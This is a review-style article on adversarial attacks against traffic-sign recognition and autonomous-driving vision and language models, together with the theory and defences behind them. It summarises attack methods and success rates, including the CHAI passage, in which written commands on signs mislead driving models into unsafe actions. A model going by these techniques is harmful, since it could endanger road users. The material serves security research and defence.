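If spatial memorization makes appearing attacks easier, they should do better on production cars, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a picture that a detector labels as a road sign but that looks to people like street art or a logo. Of 121 people shown such images, only 21% thought they saw a real sign.

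The researchers tested DiffSign on cars from two leading brands, using pictures meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign on one and a "Children Crossing" sign on the other. They drove past each set-up ten times, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory, and the display showed the false sign in 97% of runs overall. As in the earlier study, the effect was on the display. The evidence that a car would brake comes from a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier appearing attacks never made the car stop, and Ma and colleagues attributed the difference to range. In a comparison on filmed signs, DiffSign worked from 30 metres away and SIB only from about 15.

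Two older demonstrations did change how production cars drove. In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The group put a few small stickers on the road, and Autopilot detected them as a lane marking and steered a Tesla Model S towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to.

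In 2020 the security company McAfee described a test in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. Its researchers had begun with computed stickers, but later used a short strip of black tape, which required no computation, to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read the sign as 85, and its cruise control began to accelerate. Mobileye said it did not consider this an adversarial attack because the altered sign could also confuse a person, and that self-driving cars would also rely on other data, such as maps. McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign.

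Investigators have not attributed any publicly known crash to a doctored sign. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are impractical. Few people have a motive to try one, vandals have easier ways to cause harm, and most cars that recognise signs still have a driver who can correct a mistake. If an attack did cause a crash, investigators might also blame the driver or an ordinary software fault.

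### Driving models that use language

The tests so far involved detectors with a fixed list of labels. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and text and describes the scene or recommends an action in words. Others use a vision-language-action model, which also plans the car's path. Such models can read text in the camera's view, which gives attackers another way to mislead them.

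Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked these models with signs carrying plain written commands. Their method searches first for effective wording, then for the colour, font, size and position that make the model most likely to follow the command. In one example, DriveLM, a driving system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model's decision was to drive on. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of simulated tests on DriveLM and, in the best case, at least 87% of tests on a real robotic vehicle, though not a production car. It required no access to the model's weights. The model reads these signs as a person would, unlike the stickered stop signs, but wrongly treats a stranger's sign as an instruction.

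Computed patterns work on these models too. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA driving simulator. The bus-shelter pattern was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed, and the billboard pattern was meant to make it recommend turning towards a barrier. A pattern computed for one of three driving models kept 73% to 91% of its effectiveness on the other two. It also produced the attacker's intended result in about 65% to 79% of frames, so a majority vote over frames would not have prevented the error.

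That is much better transfer than older attacks achieved on production cars, but the comparison is uneven. The three models are openly available, two of them share a type of image encoder, and the tests involved no printing, real cameras or carmakers' software.

An attacker can also adjust the pattern during the drive. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a screen on the back of a simulated lead car. A rear-facing camera recorded how the car behind responded, and software changed the displayed pattern to steer that car left, right or straight ahead. Adjusting the pattern avoids much of the difficulty of the original stickers, whose single fixed pattern had to work from every distance. In the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the car behind to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. It worked on both a vision-language-action model and an older kind of driving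 network. The physical tests used DonkeyCar, a small-scale robotic car.

Systems that use a second camera to measure distance can also be fooled. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on this method, called stereo vision, which matches points between the two cameras' images. Repeated stripes or checks give the software several plausible matches, and it can pick the wrong one. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear close enough to trigger automatic braking. They tested the attack in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error. The team also developed defences, including a change to conventional stereo software that makes it recognise repeated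 patterns and avoid the wrong match.

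## What the attack shows about brittleness and security

People cite the stickered stop sign to support three claims that don't depend on each other: that neural networks process images differently from people, that vandals endanger automated cars, and that adversarial robustness (a model's ability to stay correct on inputs chosen to fool it) deserves research.

### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

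No driver would mistake the stickered sign for a speed-limit sign, so the network must have relied on something that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential account of what that might be. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so the classifier learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint or strange for people to notice. An attacker who alters those patterns can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person.

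Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average, meaning the feature is correlated with the correct label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5 for both a sign's shape and a faint texture, and the attacker can lower it by 0.2 for the shape and by 1 for the texture. The shape still averages 0.3, but the texture falls to −0.5 and is now correlated with the wrong label, which makes it a non-robust feature.

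To show that real data contain such features, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and trucks. For each image, they picked a new label at random, added a faint perturbation that made a trained network assign that label, and relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

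In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It could have learned to do this only from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs. This would also explain transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar images would learn many of the same non-robust features.

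Later work has narrowed the theory. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features on ordinary labelled training and on three training methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the worst-performing method reached 79% of its normal accuracy with robust features but only 31% with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

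Some adversarial examples may not use non-robust features at all, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same network from different random starting points. A perturbation that exploits a pattern in the data should affect all the copies, while one that affects a single copy exploits a quirk, or "bug", of that copy. Very faint perturbations were often bugs, while stronger ones mostly used non-robust features. Bugs were also fragile. Random cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the correct label about 86% of the time for perturbations designed to fool only one copy, against less than 5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

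A sticker pattern has to work despite similar changes, so it may use features that many networks share. But the original stickers did not fool YOLO, and Crawford and colleagues tested only digital noise. It is still unknown why the stickers in particular worked.

Networks may also be vulnerable because of how they store what they learn. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the concepts then overlap. Three concepts in a two-dimensional space can be at most 120 degrees apart, so moving by 1 along one concept's direction lowers the reading for each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable in artificial test cases. It presents this as adding to explanations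 based on the data, not replacing them.

People may respond slightly to the same patterns. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, perturbed in different ways, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. With unlimited time, people chose the same version as networks a few percentage points more often than chance. Earlier results conflicted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate a machine's label, but in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* the agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Perturbations that can determine a network's answer therefore influence people slightly at most.

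*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would also use non-robust features if they could see them. That question is hard for some tasks but not for road signs, because a stop sign means what people have agreed it means, so a label that no driver would give it is wrong.

The sticker attack is good evidence that a network can label a real object seen through a camera differently than a person would. It is weaker evidence about machine vision in general, because the network was small and had only 17 possible labels.

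### A bag over the sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case against treating the stickers as a danger on the road. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written some of the early work on adversarial examples. They argued that security research should start from what a real attacker wants and can do, and examined the stop sign because it was perhaps the most common scenario in papers on defences.

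Suppose an attacker wants automated cars to crash at an intersection. Computing a sticker pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the cars' software. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and the detector would miss a fallen sign from every distance and angle, in any light.

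Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. A car that handles those cases safely should also cope when stickers hide a sign from its detector. Without that ability, the car is dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

Actual systems may fall short of what designers ought to achieve. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the car often ran the stop sign when redesigned stickers kept it from detecting the sign. But a bag over the sign would have worked too, so the comparison with cruder methods still holds.

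One plausible reply, though it lacks direct evidence, is that stickers may stay up longer. People quickly notice a missing stop sign, which is dangerous for every driver, but may ignore what looks like graffiti. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that a less noticeable attack could last longer and be easier to deny. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, wrote that most people would take the stickers for vandalism, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is Ma and colleagues' survey, in which few people mistook disguised pictures for real signs, but it did not measure whether anyone would report or remove them.

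Better evidence supports the claim that a misread sign can be worse than an absent one. A car gets no new instruction from a missing speed-limit sign, but a misread one can make it speed up, as McAfee's altered sign did with a 2016 Tesla. Appearing attacks can also create an instruction where none existed. But McAfee needed only black tape, which also supports Gilmer and colleagues' point that crude methods are enough. For a stop sign, the difference may be small, because a car fails to stop whether it reads the sign as "Speed Limit 45" or doesn't see it at all.

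The remaining reply is that one expert can compute a pattern and anyone can then print it. In a dissenting passage of the same paper, Goodfellow made the related point that, for security, it matters whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The evidence is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests on production cars, the two successful attacks worked every time, but only on one car. Copying a pattern also removes only the need for expertise, since someone still has to visit each sign, as they would to cover it with a bag.

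On this evidence, the stickers add little to what a vandal can already do to a stop sign. Attacks that make a car read a false instruction are more concerning, because removing a sign cannot do that.

### Defences and their cost in ordinary accuracy

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step the computer searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly:

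minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of [ max over δ: J(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The result depends on which perturbations δ the search allows. Researchers usually allow a small change to every pixel, but stickers make a large change to a few pixels.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this mismatch matters. They trained the sticker team's small network design on the same collection of US signs, then used the team's mask to simulate an untargeted version of the sticker attack on images of 40 stop signs. They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label the network gives most often.

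Their own defence, occlusion training, instead searches for a single rectangle that can sit anywhere in the image and have any contents. The search slides a grey square of 7 by 7 pixels over the 32-by-32 image to find where it most disrupts the network's classification, then computes the most disruptive pattern to put there. A quicker version uses the network's gradients to narrow down the positions. The table gives the results for the strongest attack.

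| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary signs of all types | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25% |
| Adversarial training | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Occlusion training, quicker search | 95.8% | 84% |

Standard adversarial training left the network wrong more than half the time. Occlusion training worked much better, even though it never used the stickers' actual layout. But with the full search, the error rate on ordinary signs rose from 1.3% to 7.5%. These errors were on other types of sign, since the network still recognised all 40 unaltered stop signs.

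Gilmer and colleagues had warned that an attacker can change nothing and simply wait for the network to misread an ordinary sign, which becomes more likely if a defence adds errors. Goodfellow replied that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. If Wu and colleagues' stop-sign results held for every type of sign, the full search would reduce total errors only when more than about 9% of signs carried stickers, and the quicker search only when more than about 5% did. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but missing a stop sign is worse than most.

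A defence that passes its designers' tests may still fail against a new attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how one group found ways to break all thirteen published defences it examined. Certified defences avoid this problem with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It blanks out part of the image with a square mask, trying enough positions that at least one mask, call it A, completely covers the patch. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, that answer is correct because it matches the answer under A. If the answers differ, the defence tests each minority answer by adding a second mask in each position in turn, and accepts the answer only if it never changes. A wrong answer fails this test because adding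 A removes the patch and restores the correct label. A's own answer would pass if it were in the minority, so if no minority answer passes, the majority answer must be correct.

The proof holds only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that road signs make this difficult. A mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80. With 36 mask positions, the classifier has to be right in all 666 combinations. A normally trained network was right in all of them for only 4.8% of 2,000 images of German signs. Training on masked images raised the share to 60.0%.

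Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.2% for a normally trained network without the defence to 93.7% with the defence and the new training, so errors rose about eightfold. The guarantee also covers only one square patch, occupying 2.4% of the image. The original attack used four separate rectangles, which a single mask of that size would not cover.

The larger models in newer driving systems are harder to protect because adversarial training takes too much computation. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for suspicious patches in the camera image and greys them out. It improved results by an average of 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against noise spread over the whole image.

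Researchers have not solved even the simpler problem of faint digital changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compared 18 networks on CIFAR-10. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, one of the most robust networks classified 71.07% of images correctly, compared with 0% for a standard network.

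One proposed geometric explanation is that a standard network's version of "cat" fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any image is close to it. The images that the network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of that class vary in roughly 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, as this explanation predicts, but this correlation does not prove the cause. Making networks more like people may not be enough to make them robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that more human-like vision models are, on average, only weakly more robust.

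Whether this work is worthwhile depends on its purpose. Goodfellow and others had proposed faint perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to more realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues observed that solutions had not carried over, and Wu and colleagues' results with stickers point the same way. Salvatore and colleagues still see the toy problem as a warm-up for AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. If researchers cannot make a network agree with people about pictures, they may find it even harder to make one follow human values. That argument supports basic research but does not depend on the stop-sign attack. The attack more directly supports studying large, local changes to real objects and testing how the whole car responds.

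### How the example is used, and a common mistake

Papers on defences against patches tend to cite the sticker study. Wu and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both cite it and correctly describe its attack as targeting sign classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology cites it in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an example of an attack that works in the physical world. Writing on AI safety can draw on the general problem without citing the study, as Salvatore and colleagues do when they connect adversarial examples to alignment.

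Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also addresses only the general problem and cites no study. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval rules.

The experiment didn't involve a self-driving car, although people often say the stickers fooled one. In the drive-by test, researchers filmed the sign with a phone from an ordinary car and later ran the classifier only on cropped frames. The changes to the sign were visible, though some accounts of adversarial examples might suggest otherwise. The closest real event to the popular story is McAfee's test with the Tesla.
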